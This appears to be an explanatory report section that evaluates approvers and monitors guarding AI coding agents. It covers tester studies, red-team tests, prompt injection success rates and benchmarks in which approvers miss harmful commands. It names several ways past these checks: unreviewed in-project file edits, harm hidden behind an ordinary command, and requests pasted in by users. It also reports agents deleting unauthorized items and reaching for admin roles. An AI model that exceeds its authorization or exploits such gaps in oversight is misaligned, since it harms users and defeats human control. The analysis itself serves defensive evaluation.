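For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

These answers suggest that many people save their attention for riskier requests. More than three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so someone who approves routine commands with little scrutiny might still notice a dangerous one. But people may overestimate how careful they are. In the smaller study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

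In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed the records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Over the same months, the approval rate for changes written by people fell in the same projects.

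Approving more of the agents' work with fewer comments may reflect declining scrutiny or a reasonable response to better code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not tell which. Reviewing a finished change is also a different task from deciding, in the middle of other work, whether to let a command run.

A person might approve something dangerous because they are tired, but also because the prompt shows them too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. If the command runs a script, even an attentive user can't tell from the prompt what the script will do.

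*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, some of them among the 80, a prompt appeared but didn't make the effect on the files clear. All 290 cases ended in damage, so they can't show how often review prevents it. But they suggest that clearer prompts would help some users, though not those who let actions run without prompts.

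People can also miss problems when they inspect an agent's work. In a controlled study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked an agent's programming work, and those who missed hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with people directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permissions. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and no dangerous command ran.

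Testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
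| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6, a gap too large to be explained by chance. These testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to catch.

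Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This is the study's most direct evidence of fatigue. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop is due to which testers remained rather than to fatigue.

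Fatigue also explains only a small part of the gap between testers and auto mode. If every tester had refused dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179, while auto mode caught 937.

### Why the testers may have missed so much

The most likely explanation is that the testers risked little by approving dangerous commands. A command that would destroy a company's data does little harm in a disposable test environment, so approving it may even have been sensible. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The setting could account for much of the low human score, but not for auto mode's high score. It also doesn't easily explain why testers got worse, since the environment was just as disposable at the start.

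The effect of being evaluated is harder to predict. People usually take more care when someone is watching, so 13.6% may overstate the share of dangerous commands they catch in ordinary work. But the figure may be too low if the testers concentrated on the coding task they thought was under evaluation, or trusted the organisers not to show them anything harmful.

The testers' level of experience is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while a chart caption that Willison quotes calls them paid developers. This matters because someone who rarely uses a shell might not recognise a dangerous command even after reading it carefully.

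The danger was obvious by design, which should have made it easier for both people and auto mode to catch. That doesn't explain why people scored low, but it probably raised auto mode's score. In March, the approver missed 17% of real overeager actions, whose danger was less obvious. Users also have little need for their own knowledge, such as which branches a colleague is still using, when a command is obviously dangerous.

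A browser game gives some idea of how well people spot dangerous commands when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed over 40,000 plays in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. They missed about a third of the threats but only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands. The second figure is close to auto mode's 11% miss rate in Anthropic's study, although the commands were different.

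The players knew it was a test, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. In real work, dangerous commands are so rare that few people could stay as alert as the players were. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. By contrast, auto mode's approver blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls in March.

Anthropic didn't publish the equivalent false-alarm rates for its tester study. An approver that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so auto mode's 89% is impressive only if it would also have let harmless commands through. The March result suggests it would have, though Anthropic has since changed the approver's model and rules.

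Anthropic sells the product and chose which results to publish, though an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers. Anthropic hasn't published the commands or said how many different ones there were. If it used only a few, auto mode's score would depend heavily on whether they happened to match its written rules. A close match could have raised the 89%, and the artificial setting could have lowered the 13.6%, even if the counts are correct.

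Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He was more sceptical of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection and wanted more independent confirmation of them.

The result matters most for people who behave like the testers. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". The tester study didn't test careful reviewers separately, so it doesn't overturn that judgement.

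### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison avoids the problem of the disposable test environment by using real work. It covers Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and includes only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a fully reversible change in the local workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database, and 10 meant irreversible harm across a company. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level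 it tested.

Users chose their own mode, which could explain much of this gap. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have done their riskiest work in manual mode, so mistakes there could do more damage even if they reviewed the work well. But auto mode sessions may have been longer, giving the agent more chances to do harm. If so, the approver performed better than the percentages suggest.

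The percentages also count only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in

0.01 × 6.3% = 0.063% of all manual sessions, and

0.03 × 2.4% = 0.072% of all auto mode sessions,

if the unflagged sessions contained none. Auto mode would look slightly worse instead of much better. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the true comparison could go either way. Nor does it give the number of sessions in each group, so readers can't judge how much of the gap might be chance.

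Grading mistakes would distort the comparison only if the grading model made different mistakes for the two modes, which could happen on the scale for explicit requests. In manual mode, a user can authorise an action by clicking "approve", but in auto mode, they may have to ask for it in writing before the approver will allow it. If the grader counted only written requests, some actions that manual users had knowingly approved would be scored as unrequested. Anthropic doesn't explain how the grader treated clicks.

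Users' standing rules may also have let some harmful actions in manual sessions run without a prompt. If so, the comparison measures manual mode as people actually use it, which is useful to a company choosing a default but is weaker evidence of how well people judge the requests they do see.

In the tester study, both sides judged the same commands, so differences in the users' work can't explain the gap. The flagged sessions involved real projects, where users had something to lose. The two comparisons have different weaknesses but both favour auto mode, which makes its advantage over typical manual use more plausible. Neither reliably shows how large that advantage is in ordinary work.

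### When the approver asks a person

An approver could also pick out the risky actions and leave the decision to the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

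People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In another group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions itself and passed the other 10 to the person. Those 10 included all seven unrequested actions, of which people blocked only 53.9%.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups. For most categories, they chose to have the agent ask each time, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about.

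Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people more careful. That suggests fatigue isn't the whole explanation, although even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals may also have been reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts this as overreach because the task didn't include it, but many travellers would welcome the call.

Auto mode avoids part of this problem because it prompts the user only after repeated denials, but if Anthropic's own argument is right, that user may no longer be reading the prompts. Yan's participants saw only a neutral description of each action, so users might make better decisions if the prompt also gave the approver's reason for blocking it. Anthropic does not report how often users approve the requests that auto mode passes to them.

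## What have outside tests found about the coding-agent approvers?

In outside tests, planted instructions almost never succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. Current Claude models ignore most of these instructions themselves, which leaves the approver little to stop. Other tests found that the approver lets many harmful actions through. It does much worse when the agent misreads an ambiguous request, or when a command's text doesn't reveal what the command will do. Nearly all of this work covers auto mode, and only one of the tests described here included Codex Auto-review.

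### Failures inserted into real sessions

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for safety, describes a pilot for Anthropic in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and had the approver judge them. It also ran fixed benchmarks, including MonitoringBench, which OpenAI used for Auto-review. Apollo's account gives no miss rates, so those figures come from Anthropic.

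According to Anthropic, the pilot lasted two weeks and covered general failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the approver, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the approver more information. That response included the checks on whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

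The unseen attacks make this better evidence than the 99% recall of Operator's monitor, which OpenAI measured after adjusting the monitor to the same attacks. But the 7% also covers attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the approver had originally missed 12% of the unseen ones, its new miss rate on them would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the new version also blocks harmless actions more often. It warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo made the attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Overeager actions could be harder to catch, since they look more like normal work.

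Apollo Research also raises design questions that measuring the miss rate can't answer. An approver that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will interrupt a lot of work that would never have done harm, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to step in. It's also unclear what counts as informed consent when a task runs for hours or days after the user's last message.

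### No successes in 720 attempts

For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios and kept them from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times against Claude Code and Codex, both with their approvers and with permission checks turned off. Anthropic reports these attack success rates:

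| Agent and model | With approver | Without permission checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The right-hand column shows how much the Claude models contributed. If each of the three faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160. Auto mode could have prevented at most those two, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The test is strong evidence that the models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence of how well auto mode would protect a model that didn't.

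Codex had more attacks to stop. The rates for Sol correspond to 137 successful attacks without permission checks and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of 69%. Full Access mode also removes the sandbox, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the reviewer. The harmful calls in some of the 42 successful attacks may never have reached the reviewer, because Codex sends a call to a connected tool for review only if the call needs approval.

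The comparison between the two companies is less reliable than the comparison within each row. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to every model tested, but Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7, while OpenAI had no reason to do the same for Sol. Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one, which should have favoured Sol if more reasoning helps.

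The figures are also specific to Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public releases on 17 July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results. Both agents used a browser integration built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in either company's own extension. This matters most for Codex, since OpenAI's models failed more often on tasks that required working from browser screenshots.

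### What zero successes can rule out

No test with a finite number of attempts can establish a success rate of exactly zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 720, the limit is about 0.4%.

However, ten runs of the same scenario aren't independent. The planted text and the user's task stay the same, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, each attack either always works or never does, so repeating it adds no evidence. *n* is then 72, and the limit rises to about 4%. Testing three models doesn't lower that figure, because they all faced the same scenarios.

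The true limit is between the two. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing results for each scenario. Sol's 42 successes, for example, could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

If every attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 170 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. But if 4% of scenarios always worked, an attacker who found one could use it on every user in the same situation. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to the ones Trajectory Labs wrote, and a new attack designed against auto mode itself might succeed more often.

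### An attack reported in August 2026

Later that month, Johann Rehberger, who had got an attack past Operator in 2025, reported success rates of 60% to 80% against auto mode in samples of five runs. With so few runs, three successes in five are compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 88%, and four in five with about 38% to 96%, but even the lowest of these rates is far above 4%.

The report shows that resisting planted instructions isn't enough to keep an agent safe from a hostile party, but it doesn't directly contradict the zero from Trajectory Labs. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, repeated the 80% figure but later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions.

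In a few runs, the agent noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. An approver that judges each action separately can make this mistake because forcibly ending a program often looks more dangerous than starting one. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to passwords or keys, and Willison agrees.

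### What the approver allows when the model doesn't help

A test of what an approver contributes has to make the agent propose harmful actions, even if it wouldn't do so by itself. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark Meta used for LlamaFirewall. For each task, their software generated tool calls that the task didn't need and recorded whether a defence would allow them.

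In one task, for example, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct call changes the payment to 1,200. Auto mode allowed this call and blocked two versions with the wrong amount.

Some unneeded calls are harmless, such as checking an account balance, while others could send money to a thief. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave each call a weight from 1, for something the user can easily undo, to 27, for irreversible actions that affect other people or money. Their main score is

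leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed / weight of all unneeded calls tested.

A defence that blocks everything scores 0, and one that allows everything scores 1. The table compares auto mode, running on Sonnet 5, with four research systems, each tested with two models. The third column counts the AgentDojo attacks in which the defence would have allowed every call the attacker needed.

| Defence | Leakage | Attacks allowed | Legitimate calls refused | Loss in tasks completed |
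|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 0.30 | 74 of 581 | 1% to 3% | 3 percentage points |
| Four research systems | 0.08 to 0.13 | 16 to 46 of 609 | 5% to 40% | 0 to 46 percentage points |

Auto mode let through much more than the other systems but rarely interfered with legitimate work. This fits its purpose, since Anthropic designed it to block dangerous actions, not all unnecessary ones. It allowed 54% of unnecessary calls when all were counted equally, so it was stricter with the more harmful ones.

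The 74 attacks are harder to excuse, because for about 13% of the attacks tested, only the model's own resistance would have prevented the harm. That resistance is strong, and AgentDojo's standard attack failed against the team's agent even without a defence. But a user who runs auto mode with a weaker model, or faces an attack that gets past the current one, would get less protection than they might expect from Trajectory Labs' 0% result.

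Some features of the set-up make the score less precise. Sharma and colleagues put each call in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent would propose it. The agent didn't always comply, and the missing calls may include the most obviously harmful ones, which auto mode would probably have blocked. The team also labelled 73% of the test calls by their own rules, because the benchmark couldn't confirm them. The tasks involve banking, travel and office work, while Anthropic built auto mode for programming.

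During set-up, the team put the instruction in the user's message instead, and auto mode allowed every call. The approver treats the user's words as consent, so it offers little protection if an attacker can persuade the user to paste in a harmful request.

### Ambiguous requests and unreviewed edits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the threat Anthropic cares about most, an agent that does more than the user authorised. In April 2026, the researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests, none involving an attacker, to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files.

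Some requests named an exact target, while others only hinted at what the user wanted, with wording such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each request covered either one item or a range, in either a low-risk environment or one where mistakes would affect other people. In every case, a fixed rule based on the ticket, the owner and the environment defined what the agent could touch. Anything else counted as unauthorised, even if it looked almost identical.

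The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected at least one unauthorised item:

| Chore | Dangerous actions | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 93% |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

Of the 115 missed actions, 51 never reached the approver because they were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project's list of stored files instead. It was using the tool it had and wasn't trying to evade the approver.

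Programmers can usually undo such edits in ordinary code, but that helps less if the file controls a live system and other software applies the change immediately, which is how some companies manage their servers. The benchmark used files to stand in for live systems, so it counted every such edit as a real deletion, although in many real projects editing a local list would delete nothing. Without the stored-file chore, which accounts for nearly all the unreviewed dangerous edits, the overall miss rate would be 64%.

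The approver also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed, or about 32%. In the higher-risk environment it blocked more dangerous actions, but also many more safe ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that it relies partly on how drastic a command looks. It missed 94% of dangerous actions when the request named a single item, compared with 78% for the widest requests, though differences between the chores explain part of that gap.

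Auto mode made little difference overall. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with it and 38 without it. The team ran each task only once in each mode, so the four-task difference could be due to chance.

### Why 81% doesn't contradict 17%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* and Anthropic's March test tested the approver on very different tasks. Anthropic ran its approver on all 52 of its overeager actions, so its 17% miss rate doesn't include actions that skip the review. The comparable miss rate from Ji and colleagues is 70%, since the approver allowed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions that it did review.

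The remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had all drawn attention already, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. The approver didn't see tool results, so it often couldn't have known that a branch was off limits. The test also counts every unauthorised item equally, whether an abandoned experiment or a live service.

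Ji and colleagues say the rates aren't directly comparable, but later work can obscure this. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) quotes the 17% and the 81% in consecutive sentences, which makes the second look like a correction of the first.

The miss rate users experience depends on how often their agents face each kind of case. If half the dangerous actions resembled Anthropic's examples and half resembled the benchmark's, auto mode would miss about 49%. Nobody has published the real mix. Anthropic has also changed the approver's model and rules since April, though most edits inside a project still go unreviewed.

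The labels seem sound enough. Claude Opus labelled each action using the fixed rule, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would lower the 81% by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Harm hidden behind an ordinary command

An approver can also miss harm when the request is clear. Suppose a user asks the agent to update a database with the project's own update command. The command does the update, but the code behind it also deletes three tables. The approver could miss this because the user asked for that command and nothing in its text is suspicious.

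*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloFS-Ext, a benchmark built around this problem. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the agent runs a tool that does what the user asked but also destroys a file. Each is paired with a safe task that has the same request and command but harmless code, so an approver that reads only the request and command can't tell the two apart.

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in four of the dangerous tasks (3.9%) and the harmless command in four of the twins (3.9%), so it showed no ability to distinguish them. The table gives the full results and those from SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 tasks in which the agent might leak a password, delete data or weaken security.

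| Approver | Hidden harm: file destroyed | Hidden harm: task completed safely | Safe twins blocked | SABER: harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% | – | 19.7% |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| Caper, running in Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

The lower rate of destroyed files with auto mode is weak evidence that it helped. The 95% intervals overlap (53% to 72% with auto mode and 62% to 79% without), and the runs without an approver used different agent software. Auto mode blocked few of the harmful commands, so most of the surviving files survived for other reasons, such as the agent choosing another method or not finishing.

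These results come from a modified version of auto mode, not the one Anthropic ships. Wu and colleagues used the official Claude Code program with Anthropic's rules and two-stage review, but replaced the approver's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and ran the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company. They used a recent version of the program, 2.1.288. Soldani dates the change that made auto mode the starting mode on every plan to version 2.1.283.

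The replacement probably matters more for SABER, where a better model might recognise danger in the command or the conversation. On the hidden-harm tasks, Anthropic's own model would have received the same uninformative text. Even if the agent had read the tool's code first, auto mode would not have shown that code to the approver. A stronger agent might have noticed the problem and refused to run the tool, but that protection would have come from the agent rather than the approver.

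Caper, the team's own system, avoids the problem by running the command before deciding. It copies the agent's sandbox, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which passwords the command read and which connections it attempted. An approver receives a short report of these effects and either keeps the result or restores the copy. In the comparison with auto mode inside Claude Code, both approvers used the same model, so the large improvement on hidden harm came from the information and how Caper used it.

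A stricter approver wouldn't have been enough. The approver blocked 1.0% of the safe twins with the report, in the team's own agent software, but 61.8% when the team removed the report and kept the same model and instructions.

The delay is modest. A typical review took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command that went ahead. But Caper can only undo what happens inside its sandbox, so it couldn't test deleting a branch on a shared server and then restore the branch. A malicious tool might also do nothing harmful during the trial and cause damage later. Neither benchmark includes such a tool, and the team designed YoloFS-Ext to test the kind of harm that Caper can observe.

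Wu and colleagues left Codex out because most of the harm in their benchmarks would happen inside its default sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check commands.

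## What do the designers leave undisclosed?

Anyone with an account can run Claude Code and test its approver, as several research teams did. Most people choosing an agent won't do that, so they depend on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what was public about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. More than half of its entries on safety have no public information.

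### How the Index chose and documented agents

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue high-level goals, change things through its tools and handle loosely worded tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls on its own. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

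Finally, the agent had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suited to general tasks. The last condition excluded coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code met it because it can do general tasks by writing code.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations. They didn't test how the agents behaved. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The researchers distinguished "none found" from "none", using "none" when they had confirmed that the item was absent.

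Developers had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and they gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. Most entries therefore rest on the researchers' reading of public documents. A developer that tested its agent thoroughly but published nothing would look the same in the Index as one that never tested it. Developers can still send corrections through the Index's website.

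### What the Index found

| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A company safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Some information on outside testing | 7 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| An agent-specific system card | 4 |

The four agents in the last row are ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Four may be too high a count, because elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT agent and Google's system have dedicated cards. Their entry for Claude Code cites the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents, but a model's results may not reflect the permission system around it.

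The figure for outside testing is also imprecise. The paper names only three agents with documented outside tests: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Some of the other four may have published very little. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tested its agents but doesn't give the method or the results.

Browser agents had no public information in 60% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat agents. This gap is serious because browser agents routinely read text written by strangers. Perplexity's Comet browser had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the Index, yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside test of the agent.

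Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but a completed field can contain little evidence. Across the Index, the completed fields averaged 14 words.

The website of the AI Agent Index (2025) is now labelled "Updated 2025 Edition", and there appears to be no 2026 edition. The Index therefore predates auto mode and Auto-review, and it still lists ChatGPT agent and Atlas, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

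### What each guard's designers disclosed

The Index covers whole products. The table below looks more closely at the guards in seven stacks. For ChatGPT agent, the table covers the prompt injection monitors but not the biology monitors. For the two coding agents, it covers the approver.

"Partly" means the company gives the item for only some checks or tests, or describes it without giving the result. "No" means "none found", as in the Index, so the company may have the information or have published it somewhere less prominent.

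| | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Chrome's agent | Claude in Chrome | LlamaFirewall | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats named | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking model named | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules or code public | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Test-set size | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
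| Origin of test cases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miss rate | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False-alarm rate | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Adaptive testing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Production figures | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Results updated after launch | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

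Designers who explain how a system works don't always disclose how well it performs or how they tested it. Google explains how Chrome's checks fit together but publishes no test of them. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's code and policy but not the number of cases used to measure its recall. Anthropic gives the size of each main test set for auto mode but describes part of the approver's instructions without publishing the text.

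A later product can also come with less information than the one before it, as the columns for Operator and ChatGPT agent show.

Some "yes" entries need qualifying. Anthropic has published newer results for auto mode, but they come from different tests, so they don't update the original miss rate on overeager actions. Anthropic also gives no separate figures for the probe that scans what the agent reads.

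### What readers can't work out

If a company doesn't name the threats it tested, a reader can't tell whether a high score is relevant. A monitor that detects hostile web pages may do nothing to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files. Designers named the threats for all seven guards, but this is the easiest item to disclose.

Companies replace their checking models, so a reader who doesn't know which model was used can't tell whether an old result still applies. The reader also can't tell whether the checker is the same model as the agent, in which case the two may miss the same problems.

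When the rules are secret, users learn what a check forbids mainly when it blocks them. Outsiders also can't tell whether a check missed an action because the model misapplied a good rule or because no rule covered that action. The first problem might call for a better model, while the second needs only a new rule.

Without the size of the test set, a reader can't judge how much of a result is luck. If a check catches 9 out of 10 dangerous actions, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 60% to 98%. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, its measured recall is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%.

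The interval is useful only if the test cases resemble the ones users will face, so their origin matters. Designers might have used the same cases to tune the check, or written artificial mistakes that are easier to spot than real ones. Repeating the test requires the cases themselves, not just a full description of them, and companies may have good reasons to keep cases from real work private. LlamaFirewall's AgentDojo result is the easiest of the main results to check, since both the scanners and the benchmark are public.

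A miss rate doesn't measure how often a check blocks harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 500 harmless actions a day that need review. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% would cause about one mistaken block a day, and a rate of 10% would cause about 50. Two checks with these false-alarm rates could have the same miss rate, but many users would switch off the second one.

A false-alarm rate without a miss rate is no more useful, because a check that allows everything never raises a false alarm. Precision can't replace the false-alarm rate either, because readers can't convert one into the other unless they know the mix of test cases.

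Without adaptive testing, the results cover only attacks that weren't designed to beat that particular defence. They can show that a check stops familiar attacks, but not how long an attacker who studies the check would need to get past it.

Production figures are needed to estimate how much harm gets through. If an approver reviews *N* actions, a share *p* of them are dangerous and its recall is *r*, then

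dangerous actions allowed = *Np*(1 − *r*).

An approver that reviews a million actions with 90% recall lets through about 10 dangerous ones if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and about 1,000 if one in 100 is. Laboratory tests can estimate the recall, *r*, but measuring the share of actions that are dangerous, *p*, requires data from real use.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, but doesn't report how many comparable actions auto mode allowed. In one case, Claude tried to end processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and delete resources in use for training. In another, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. These cases show that the approver can stop serious harm, but not how often it fails to.

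Users of Auto-review can find out some of this themselves. According to OpenAI, Codex keeps transcripts of the review sessions by default, so a company could count the denials and check how many were mistaken. Estimating how many dangerous actions were approved would take much longer, because someone would have to search the approvals, which far outnumber the denials.

If a company doesn't update its published results after launch, those results may no longer apply to the current product. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer of 2026, but its published recall figure dates from April, and the new version could be better or worse than that figure suggests.

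### The argument over publishing defences

OpenAI withheld the details of the injection attacks on ChatGPT agent, and of its fixes, because it didn't want to guide future attackers. Publishing a guard's rules carries the same risk, since attackers can look for harmful actions that the rules don't cover. Someone with a full copy of a guard can practise against it in private until an attack works, without the company seeing the failed attempts. PromptGuard 2 is especially exposed to this, since anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download it.

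The strength of this argument depends on what the company withholds. The next attacker can directly use a working attack, but not the number of cases in a test or a false-alarm rate. Attackers might learn from a poor miss rate which product to try first, though they could also learn that by trying several. Security is therefore a much better explanation for the missing rules in the table than for the missing figures.

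OpenAI has made public both Auto-review's default policy and the code that limits repeated denials. Trębacz and colleagues expect useful oversight of agents to require "iteration across real deployments, adversarial testing, and community scrutiny". Anthropic is less open about auto mode, though users can run a single command to print its default rules.

Publishing the policy probably does OpenAI little harm. Attackers can install Codex and experiment with the reviewer anyway, so secrecy would only slow them down. Companies can also replace part of the default policy with their own text, so an outsider who has read the default won't know exactly what a particular company's reviewer will refuse.

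This reply is weaker for a monitor like Operator's, which ran on OpenAI's own servers. Attackers could practise against it only on the live service, where OpenAI had a chance to notice the attempts and update the monitor. With a public copy, they could have practised without OpenAI seeing.

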